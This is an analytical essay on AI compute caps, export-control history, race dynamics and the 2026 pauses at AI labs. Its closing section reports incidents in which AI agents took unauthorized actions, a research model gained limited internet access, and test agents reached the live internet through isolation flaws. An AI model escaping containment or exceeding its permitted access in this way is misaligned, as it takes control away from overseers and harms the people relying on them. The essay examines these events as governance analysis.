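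About half of the innovations would have been possible under either of two very strict limits. The first limited researchers to the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and the second to the speed of eight H100s, the Nvidia chip that most proposals use as their unit. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations on one machine with eight older chips. That is 1/25,000 of the strict threshold in the draft treaty and 1/250 of the level at which inspectors would have to approve a run. Nine of the innovations took almost no operations, because they did the same mathematics more efficiently and could be checked without training a model. Some of those still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's memory among many chips, needed the equivalent of about fifty H100s.

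Barnett favours restraint but concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. Even this may overstate their effect, because the limits he modelled apply to everything a researcher runs over some period, whereas the strict threshold in the draft treaty applies to each run separately and would permit any number of small experiments.

He may also have underestimated the effect. He counted only the experiments in the original papers, leaving out failures and much of the later work that showed the methods still worked at large scale. He also left out post-training and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories. Among innovations that needed significant computation, the amount required grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95 percent interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that growth continued until 2028, the median innovation would take 10²⁴ operations, and caps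 at that level might begin to slow research.

Losing half the innovations may not mean losing half the progress, because some innovations matter far more than others. The strict caps would have permitted the transformer, for example. If a cap did halve the pace, so that two years brought the progress that one year used to bring, it would last twice as long, or 8.4 years instead of 4.2 when D / C is 100 and g starts at 3.

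AI systems that do research could have the opposite effect. They run on inference, which a training cap does not limit. When g varies, the cap fails once the accumulated total of ln g reaches ln(D / C). In the same example, if ln g doubles smoothly each year because each generation of AI researchers speeds up work on the next, the cap lasts 2.0 years. If ln g halves each year instead, the requirement never falls by more than a factor of about five, and the cap holds indefinitely. Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down can therefore matter more than its initial pace.

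How much automated AI researchers could speed up progress depends on how many experiments they need to run. Carlsmith notes that work on algorithms now relies heavily on compute for experiments. If that continues, a system that produces a thousand promising ideas a day will still need chips to test them.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett counts a model that can substantially automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous, even if it can do no other harm. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control inference too. Scher and colleagues wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously reach that level, which made their monitoring problem easier. OpenAI has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra "high" for speeding up AI development. The rating doesn't show how much faster algorithms will improve, but a treaty that doesn't cover inference is harder to defend now than it was in 2025.

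### More capability without a larger training run

Developers can make a finished model more capable by using more computation when it runs. "Reasoning" models write out long workings before they answer, and a user can also request many attempts and keep the best. If a single attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, a hundred independent attempts include at least one success 87 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). Repeated attempts help only if the user can recognise a success, which someone trying to break into a computer usually can.

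*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) records a disagreement over whether thresholds should count only pretraining or also post-training and inference. The draft treaty counts every process that adjusts a model's weights, but not inference. Barnett suggests that inference on a dangerous scale might need clusters so large that inspectors would already be monitoring them. He may be right, but small clusters can also run a lot of inference. The treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. At half its rated speed, a cluster of that size could generate about 40,000 tokens a second, or over 3 billion a day, from a model with 100 billion weights, although memory speed would reduce this in practice.

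Distillation is another way to get more from a small training run. A developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, and the student's total does not include the operations used for the teacher. Training a student with 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of a teacher's answers takes about 4 × 10²¹ operations, less than half of the draft treaty's lowest threshold. Ansari lists distillation among the ways to get around a threshold and notes that none of the jurisdictions he surveyed has an independent way to check for it.

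A student model doesn't usually surpass its teacher, so distillation mainly spreads abilities that some model already has. If a cap has kept every model below the dangerous level, distillation is unlikely to produce a dangerous one. But some models were already above the cap when it began, and many of them have open weights that nobody can withdraw. The treaty's separate limit of 10²³ operations restricts how far anyone may modify those models, but doesn't by itself stop people from using them as teachers. For runs above 10²² operations, inspectors could prevent this by leaving distillation off the treaty's list of approved techniques.

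A developer might also divide a forbidden run among many small clusters. The chips in a training run normally exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods such as DiLoCo let each cluster train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the clusters merge their changes over an ordinary internet connection. A cluster of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Two hundred such clusters could perform 10²⁶ in one year for $100 million, if dividing the work did not reduce efficiency. The draft treaty forbids owners from linking clusters this way, but each cluster on its own would be legal and unmonitored. Barnett reports that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing improvements to these methods.

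### Hooker's objection

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute predicts risk poorly. She wrote that the relation between the two is uncertain and changes quickly, so thresholds of the kind governments were adopting would probably fail to reduce risk. In one of her examples, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights outperformed Falcon, an older model with 180 billion. Although Llama 3 was trained on far more text, its training took only about a fifth as many operations, by the usual rule of thumb.

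A poor correlation between compute and risk means that a law like SB 53 misses some risky models and scrutinizes some harmless ones. A ban on training above a compute cap can tolerate a poor correlation better, because it only requires that nobody can train a dangerous model below the cap. A low enough cap would meet this requirement even if most of the models it prevented were harmless, though losing those models would then be a large part of the ban's downside.

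Hooker's examples do reveal a weakness in the formula, which treats D as a single number. D depends on a developer's data and skill, so the formula should use the lowest value any developer can achieve. If the best team needs a tenth of the compute an average team needs, then at g = 3 the cap fails 2.1 years earlier than the formula predicts for the average team. Specialised systems are an even bigger problem for a cap, because one low enough to stop a dangerous biological tool that took as little compute as AlphaFold would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

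She recommended thresholds that change over time and an index combining compute with other measures of risk. Such an index would suit a law about releasing finished models, which regulators can test, better than a ban on training, because much of the information would not exist until the run was over. Scher and colleagues say they too would limit capability instead of the number of operations used in training if anyone could predict capability beforehand.

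### Lowering the cap

If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls by a factor of g each year, regulators have to divide the cap by g every year to keep that capability out of reach. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal by Miotti and Wasil under which states would meet at least annually to review the cap. With annual reviews, the cap has to start each year at least a factor of g below the compute then needed for the capability, because that requirement keeps falling between meetings. This margin is modest if g is 3 and very large if g is 60. Quarterly reviews would reduce the factor of 60 to 2.8.

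Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than any model before it. Regulators would then respond to measured progress, but only in models they knew about. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both agreed to it.

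The largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored also has to shrink. Sixteen H100s take two years to reach today's strict threshold. If the threshold falls threefold each year and regulators want an illegal run to still take two years, the limit must drop from sixteen chips to one in about two and a half years. If the threshold falls sixtyfold each year (g = 60), the limit must drop that far in eight months. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searching for hidden facilities is the first part of enforcement to fail as thresholds fall. Eventually consumer computers would be powerful enough to cross the threshold. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

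### Limiting memory and restricting research

Memory limits are meant to stop people from dividing a training run among small clusters. A cluster that trains its own copy of a model has to hold the weights and the working data for adjusting them, which takes roughly 16 bytes per weight with common methods. The draft treaty allows an unmonitored cluster 1,280 gigabytes of memory, as much as sixteen H100s have, which is enough for about 80 billion weights. A developer could split a larger model across several clusters, but the clusters would then have to communicate over slow connections at every step. Barnett thinks a memory limit might be sufficient. It would become less effective if researchers found more compact ways to store the working data or learned to get dangerous capabilities from smaller models.

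The remaining option is to reduce g directly by restricting research. Scher and colleagues would restrict work on more efficient training of general-purpose models, on distributed training, and on better AI chips and chip manufacturing. They would not restrict research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. They concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that a limit on compute would otherwise just shift progress to algorithms. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so authorities could keep in touch with most of them. Keeping in touch with these people would no longer be enough if AI systems could do the research.

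Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that a determined government could enforce such a ban within its own borders. Ruling out a secret programme in a rival country is much harder, because a small group working on algorithms doesn't need a conspicuous building. He also finds the surveillance this would require frightening in itself. He therefore doubts that a pause could last for decades, but he thinks a large coalition that controlled compute and tightened its rules over time could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years.

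His estimate is plausible if g is near 3, because a fixed cap would then last three years if it started 27 times below the dangerous level. If g is 60, the cap would have to start 216,000 times below that level to last as long. For a dangerous level of 10²⁷ operations, that would mean a cap of about 5 × 10²¹, which sixteen H100s can perform in four days.

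## What happened to limits on supercomputers, encryption and AI chips

No government has yet capped training compute, but the United States has spent decades trying to keep computing power and related software from its rivals. It based its supercomputer controls on the assumption that dangerous work needs a machine ordinary customers can't buy, and its encryption controls on the assumption that a government can hold back information that people can publish. It based its controls on AI chips, which are still in force, on the assumption that a rival that can't buy a technology will have to do without it.

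### Supercomputers

From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. Until the mid-1980s nearly every computer sold to a communist country needed official approval. Officials then gave up restricting personal computers, which manufacturers around the world were making by the million, and concentrated on the fastest machines, which weapons designers and codebreakers used.

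Limits on supercomputer exports seem to have worked well during the Cold War. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, calls the policy "effective beyond reasonable expectations" and reports few cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained a Western supercomputer. When the Soviet bloc collapsed, its computing was found to be far behind the West's, though central planning may explain much of that.

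In 1991 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, replaced a list of named models with a performance threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The table shows the level above which a computer needed a licence for export to countries such as China, Russia and India. Most of the figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for the US Congress. The last comes from *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (GAO, 2006), a review by Congress's audit office.

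| Year of decision | Licence needed above |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers (from 2000), 12,300 for civilian |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |
| 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, a new measure |

The threshold rose nearly a thousandfold in eight years, which means that it doubled about every ten months.

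Goodman and colleagues identified three conditions for such a threshold to work. Some dangerous uses must require a fast computer, hostile countries must have the expertise to exploit one, and officials must be able to keep such computers from them. A threshold can't be enforced if it lies below the most powerful computer that officials can't control, and it serves no purpose if it lies above what the dangerous uses require. Whether officials can control a computer depends on its size, how many its makers sell, how many dealers they sell through, and whether buyers can make it faster by adding processors.

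In mid-1995 the study put the most powerful uncontrollable computers at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of military research problems required at least about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including defence against anti-ship missiles, required at least about 10,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have protected both groups. But the researchers expected uncontrollable computers to reach 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, and then no control could protect the first group.

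Better methods also reduced the computing needed to solve a given problem, as they have in AI training. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. A machine that fast needed an export licence under the 1992 threshold but not under the 1994 one.

Ordinary processors then overtook the threshold. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists a single Motorola chip, on sale that October, at 2,469 MTOPS, above the limit for military buyers. A computer with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon chips reached 8,983 MTOPS, well above the limit that had applied to civilian buyers until July. Manufacturers sold these chips for everyday computers and servers, and the United States did not generally control them, so a foreign buyer could import the parts and assemble a computer that would have needed a licence if shipped whole. By 2004 new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

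Buyers could also link many permitted computers into a cluster. The State Department argued in 2002 that clustering had made the controls ineffective, although a Defense Department analysis had concluded the year before that a cluster was no real substitute for a single fast machine. Both could be right about different problems, because some calculations divide into independent parts and others require the processors to exchange results constantly. MTOPS largely ignored the connections between processors, so it was least accurate for clusters, the machines that most undermined its usefulness as a measure.

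The government had to relax the controls eventually, but it did so faster than the technology required. Between July 1999 and January 2002 the civilian threshold rose fifteenfold, while the fastest chip in these reports improved less than threefold, from 2,469 MTOPS to 6,500 for Intel's Itanium. Most of the increase came from the assumption that servers with 32 Itaniums would soon be ordinary products. The White House named ten companies that it said would sell such servers by early 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one did, and that officials had relied on what the computer industry told them. GAO's earlier *Export Controls* (1998) had also objected that the Stanford study lacked evidence for calling the machines uncontrollable.

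The purpose of the controls also changed. In 1999 the White House concluded that computers at any performance level could have significant military uses, so it based the new limits on what it could still control. The 2006 threshold was meant to preserve an American lead in the most advanced systems. In Toner's terms, officials had replaced a fixed-capability target with a frontier target. Of 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 no longer needed a licence.

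The consequences for nuclear weapons were probably limited, because a weapons programme needs more than a fast computer. McLoughlin and Fergusson point out that scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. Simulating a modern bomb takes data from real nuclear tests, which few countries have.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, US law treated most encryption software as a munition. Under a 1992 arrangement, companies could easily export products with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for American intelligence agencies to break.

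A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all but adds almost none for the user. There are about a trillion 40-bit keys, and 65,536 times as many 56-bit ones. In January 1997 a Berkeley student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. The next year the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, so it could have tried every 40-bit key in twelve seconds, but trying every 128-bit key would have taken about 10²⁰ years.

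A fixed limit on key length therefore grew stricter without any change in the law. Permitted encryption products that had once protected a customer from everyone except a government could soon be broken by a student. A compute cap grows looser instead, because a permitted training run achieves more each year. In both cases, a limit that looked reasonable when officials chose it soon had a very different effect.

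In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting messages, and it soon spread abroad. A criminal investigation followed, which Kapoor and Narayanan, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, cite as an example of how far the government went. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book, because the export rules treated printed books differently from disks. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version, which had been exported legally, and turned it back into a working program.

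The government also tried to allow strong encryption while keeping access to the encrypted communications. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators with legal authority. The following year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way to use the chip without giving investigators access. The chip used only a 16-bit code to check the data that gave them access, so a user could try random data until the chip accepted it. Each attempt had a 1 in 65,536 chance of working. Customers, especially foreign ones, had little reason to buy the chip anyway. In late 1996 the government offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a similar system for recovering keys, and in 1998 it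 dropped that condition.

Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the export controls on encryption in court in 1995. The State Department had told him he needed a licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before it did, so Bernstein never got a final ruling from that court. From January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code online if they notified the government.

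Controls on a published method fail because once one copy is abroad, anyone can duplicate it at no cost and a government can't recall it. Foreign programmers could also write good encryption programs without a copy, since the mathematics was in journals and the work took only a few skilled people. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

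Even so, the controls affected what most people used. PGP was free but awkward, and few people installed it. Most relied on whatever encryption came with their software, and for much of the 1990s the international versions of the main American web browsers used 40-bit keys. The controls probably kept a great deal of foreign traffic readable for several more years, although nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how much of it was valuable. Determined criminals and foreign armies could get strong encryption all along.

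The delay also left a security weakness that outlasted the policy. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted weak keys designed to satisfy the old export rules, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

### AI chips since October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its restricted chips but had slower connections. US officials judged that such chips provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to Allen and Goldston (2025) in a report for the think tank CSIS. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

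| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | New thresholds cover the A800 and H800, and the controls extend to more countries |
| December 2024 | The US restricts high-bandwidth memory and adds 140 companies to its blacklist |
| April to August 2025 | The US blocks the H20, a still weaker chip for China, then allows it for a share of the revenue |
| January 2026 | The US starts considering exports of the H200 case by case |
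| November 2026 | The US restricts chip sales to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely |

The latest rule closes a gap that had been public since at least May 2023, when CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* pointed out that Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, also writing for CNAS, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to infer the total from court cases, news reports and traders' claims. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*, a newer study found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models that suggest developers trained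 them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell those chips to China. The patterns don't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is two generations behind the company's best chips. Under the January rule, shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government collected a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, pressed his staff to approve sales faster.

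About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but said on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them.

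An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. Under the assumptions behind the draft treaty's limits, 10,000 H200s would take about four months to perform 10²⁶ operations. If one company could link all 600,000 of the H200s in Hong Kong, they would take two days.

### Whether the controls slowed China or helped it

The best evidence that the controls slowed China's computing comes from Chinese companies themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. When the United States restricted remote access in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Companies that want a rule withdrawn have reason to exaggerate its harm, but Chinese companies also spent money on smuggled chips and foreign data centres, which they would be unlikely to do if domestic chips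 were as good. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. That is not much more than the median estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024.

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. A protected home market gives a company like Huawei customers who would otherwise choose a better foreign product, and the revenue pays for improvements. The chips in Hong Kong are good evidence that Beijing reasons this way. It has held back three times as many H200s as the number of chips Kessler thought Huawei could produce in 2025, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, also says China had largely refused the H200 before Nvidia stopped shipping it,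 according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, before the controls, so they can't have started this effort, though they may have made it more urgent. Relaxing the controls did not reverse it, because Beijing had already decided that it could not rely on American supplies, and an offer to resume them did not restore its trust.

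These accounts are compatible, because the controls could have left China with less computing power today and a stronger chip industry in ten years. Which effect matters more depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives within three years, a shortage now is very valuable. If it takes fifteen, the United States may have given up its influence over China's chip supply before needing it.

A shortage of chips has also affected China's models less than one might expect. Chinese open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by only months, as the estimates of catch-up lag showed. Their developers have used chips more efficiently, rented others abroad, and benefited from research that American companies published. Chip controls affect how many experiments a developer can run and how many users it can serve, as well as the size of its largest training run, so the shortage may show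 more in the number of people China's AI serves than in its best benchmark score.

### How far the record applies to a compute cap

A compute cap would share some weaknesses of these controls. When a rule sets a numerical limit, designers aim just below it, as Nvidia did with the H800, and a developer under a cap would try to get the most from a permitted run. Developers could also combine small units through distributed training, much as buyers built clusters from ordinary processors. An official measure can also leave out what has come to matter most. MTOPS left out the connections between processors, and a count of training operations leaves out improvements in algorithms.

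American officials could maintain the supercomputer controls by raising the threshold and no longer restricting the older uses. But a cap meant to keep one dangerous capability out of reach has to be lowered repeatedly, against the wishes of an industry that won repeated increases in the 1990s.

Export controls also restrict a rival's purchases, which gives it a motive to build substitutes, while leaving the country that imposes them free to advance. American chip companies kept improving the processors they sold to everyone, which gradually made America's own limit less effective. A cap that bound every major power would remove one source of this pressure, since no member could legally use larger training runs to get ahead. The record of export controls therefore provides little evidence of how long a cap could last if its members wanted it, and is more useful for understanding what happens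 when some of them don't.

Encryption is a close comparison for a ban on publishing research, which the MIRI treaty would require for some AI methods, but a poor one for a limit on hardware. A publication ban would face the same problem of copying and, in the United States, probably the same constitutional objection. The unpublished weights of a frontier model fall between hardware and published research, because they are as easy to copy as PGP but outsiders can't recreate them from a journal article and a few months' work.

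The strongest reason to expect more from limits on AI hardware than from earlier controls is that so few companies can make it. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells, and three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. American companies also dominated the processor market in 1999, but officials still lost control of supercomputers because those companies sold processors to millions of customers. Large orders of AI chips go mainly to data centres, which are easier to find, and governments could track the chips after sale. These advantages would shrink if consumer chips became good enough for dangerous training runs, or if China learned to make advanced chips in large numbers without TSMC and ASML.

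## Why developers and states keep or abandon restraint

Global caps and companies' self-imposed limits, unlike export controls, require people to give up something they could have. Those who expect them to refuse usually cite the race argument that if one developer stops, a rival will build the same system a few months later, perhaps less carefully, so stopping gives up the rewards without removing the danger.

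### The race in numbers

Carlsmith tests the argument on two countries racing to build superintelligence. In his example, one country thinks that if it built superintelligence first, there would be a 50 percent risk of human extinction, and that if humanity survived, the country would lead the world order. If its rival built it first, the risk would be 60 percent, and the rival would lead the survivors. If neither rushed, the eventual risk would fall to 10 percent, and the world order would be somewhere between those two outcomes.

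The result depends on how much worse the country would find its rival's order than its own, which he doesn't quantify. Suppose the country gives a score of 0 to extinction, 1 to an order it leads, u to an order its rival leads, and (1 + u)/2 to a shared order. Suppose also that the rival reasons the same way, and that if both rush, each finishes first half the time. The country's expected scores are then as follows.

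| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × (1 + u)/2 = 0.45 + 0.45u | 0.4u |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.4u)/2 = 0.25 + 0.2u |

If its rival rushes, a country does better by rushing too whenever 0.25 + 0.2u exceeds 0.4u, which is true for any u below 1.25. A country that prefers its own order to its rival's has a u below 1, so it always does better to rush when its rival does. If the rival holds back, the country does better by also holding back when 0.45 + 0.45u exceeds 0.5, which requires a u above 1/9 (about 0.11).

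When u is below 0.11, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by rushing whatever the other does, although both would usually prefer that neither rushed. A country that would rather see humanity extinct than led by its rival has a negative u, and if its u is below −0.8, it prefers a race to shared restraint. When u is above 0.11, the race is a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but are each tempted to chase a hare alone. With u at 0.5, each country scores 0.675 if both hold back and 0.35 if both rush. In either case, neither gains by switching alone, so racing and restraint are both stable once begun.

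In a stag hunt, the decision depends on trust. If the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, it should hold back too when

q > (0.25 − 0.2u) / (0.2 + 0.25u)

It needs to be 46 percent sure of its rival when u is 0.5, and 84 percent sure when u is 0.2. Carlsmith warns that expecting the other side to defect can be self-fulfilling, because each side then has good reason to rush.

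These results are sensitive to the numbers. If holding back lowered the risk only to 30 percent, u would have to exceed 0.43 before a country did better by matching its rival's restraint. Restraint therefore looks much better to people who expect the extra time to produce real progress on safety. However, a race may be more dangerous than the figures in the table suggest. If both countries finished their systems and the two could fail independently, humanity would survive only 20 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.4). Rushing when the rival also rushes would then score 0.1 + 0.1u, and any country with a u above one third would do better to hold back even if its rival didn't.

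### When one side doubts the danger

Now suppose one country thinks the risk of extinction is zero, while the other believes the danger is real. With u at 0.5, the first country scores 1 by rushing against a restrained rival and 0.75 if it holds back too, so it rushes. It also has no reason to sign an agreement, because it expects 0.75 whether both hold back or both rush, and any loss from delay would leave it worse off. The second country can foresee that its rival will rush. It then scores 0.35 by rushing and 0.2 by holding back, so it rushes too, even though it fears the race that the first country's disbelief has caused.

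With u still at 0.5, a country will prefer shared restraint if its risk estimates are at least about 59 percent as high as Carlsmith's, which means a 29 percent risk if it builds first and 6 percent if both countries hold back. But a country that puts the risk at 5 percent will rush, so evidence about the danger could do more for restraint than diplomacy between governments that disagree about it.

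### More teams and better information

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains the best-known formal model of a race to build advanced AI. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. That AI is safe with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between teams.

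Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the follower has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ, which is then also roughly its score. If it lets the leader win, it scores s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is better for the follower when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without making it worthwhile for the follower to overtake. Halving the enmity doubles this limit, up to the maximum safety of 1.

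With more teams, the leader is likely to have a closer follower. If enmity is total (e = 1) and capability ranges from 0 to 1 (μ = 1), the leader among n teams is ahead by 1/(n + 1) on average. Under the same conditions, if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team chooses a safety level of 1/n.

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows the capabilities | Chance if everybody does |
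|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, information makes the race more dangerous because a close follower knows that a small cut in safety will put it ahead. The danger is lower when skill matters much more than cutting corners. At μ = 4, two hostile teams that know each other's capabilities face a disaster risk of about 23 percent, and two teams with no information about capabilities take full precautions.

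In this model, the harmful information is how capable a rival is. That doesn't mean developers should keep everything secret, because the model gives teams no way to observe one another's precautions or make an agreement, and in the stag hunt a country needs to know whether its rival is holding back.

### Spending a lead

A developer with a comfortable lead can slow down without losing it. Carlsmith calls this "burning a lead". If a developer is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of its rival's pace, it stays ahead for

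L / (1 − f) months

A developer with a three-month lead could stop for three months or work at half speed for six. Either way, it has three more months than it would at full speed, and then its rival catches up. The strategy also tempts everyone to race for a lead they can use later to slow down, which makes all the leads shorter.

The alternative, which he calls dropping out of the race, is to stop even if that means falling behind. A developer might do this because it refuses to be the one that causes a catastrophe, and it could still publish safety research that others can use. But the developers who carry on would still pose a danger.

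Anthropic's policy moved from pausing regardless of competitors towards slowing down only when it is ahead. The company once committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities got ahead of its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This policy is the best response to a rival that is expected to rush, but it also gives the rival less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic.

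Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that the gap between one American AI company and the next is seldom longer than a few months, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One company acting alone might therefore be able to slow down for three months without losing its lead, while all the American companies slowing together might have as much as a year. This is a strong argument for national rules, and Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about them. Under such rules, a company would have to present a safety case to a regulator before building its next system. The regulator would not build AI itself, so companies could keep competing and keep their methods secret from one another.

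### The pauses of 2026

Both companies held back some of their work in the second half of 2026.

| Date | Measure | Duration | Did it follow an incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI slows development of Astra | Until safeguards were in place; release began on 3 September | No |
| August | OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for models it means to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Yes, in part |
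| August | Anthropic pauses training of some unreleased models | Several weeks | Yes |
| 20 September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Yes |
| 30 November | Anthropic postpones the pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | No, according to Anthropic |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for interrupting reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. The first was the break-in at Hugging Face, which did not involve the model Astra. The second was early evidence that Astra might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. OpenAI slowed Astra's development because a framework written before the model existed required safeguards at that level of capability, which makes this the clearest case of a company keeping a commitment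 it made in advance.

Anthropic paused some AI training in August after two incidents reported in late July (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). Days before OpenAI announced its own pause, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause while its safeguards held, and had pointed to a 186-page risk report (The Next Web, *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*). OpenAI paused training in September after one of its research models gained limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October, which OpenAI announced on 23 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). During the pause, teams of AI agents testing OpenAI's isolation measures reached the live internet through flaws that OpenAI then fixed (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day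 pause over security concerns*).

Most of the pauses followed incidents. An incident persuades managers that their own systems are dangerous, and a public one also makes competitors more likely to slow down at the same time. But a developer that waits for an incident before pausing is relying on the first serious one being survivable.

It is harder to establish how much the pauses set the companies back, since most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI writes that securing its research environments involved "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. In August, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The reassigned teams had to meet security criteria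 before they could return to their old jobs.

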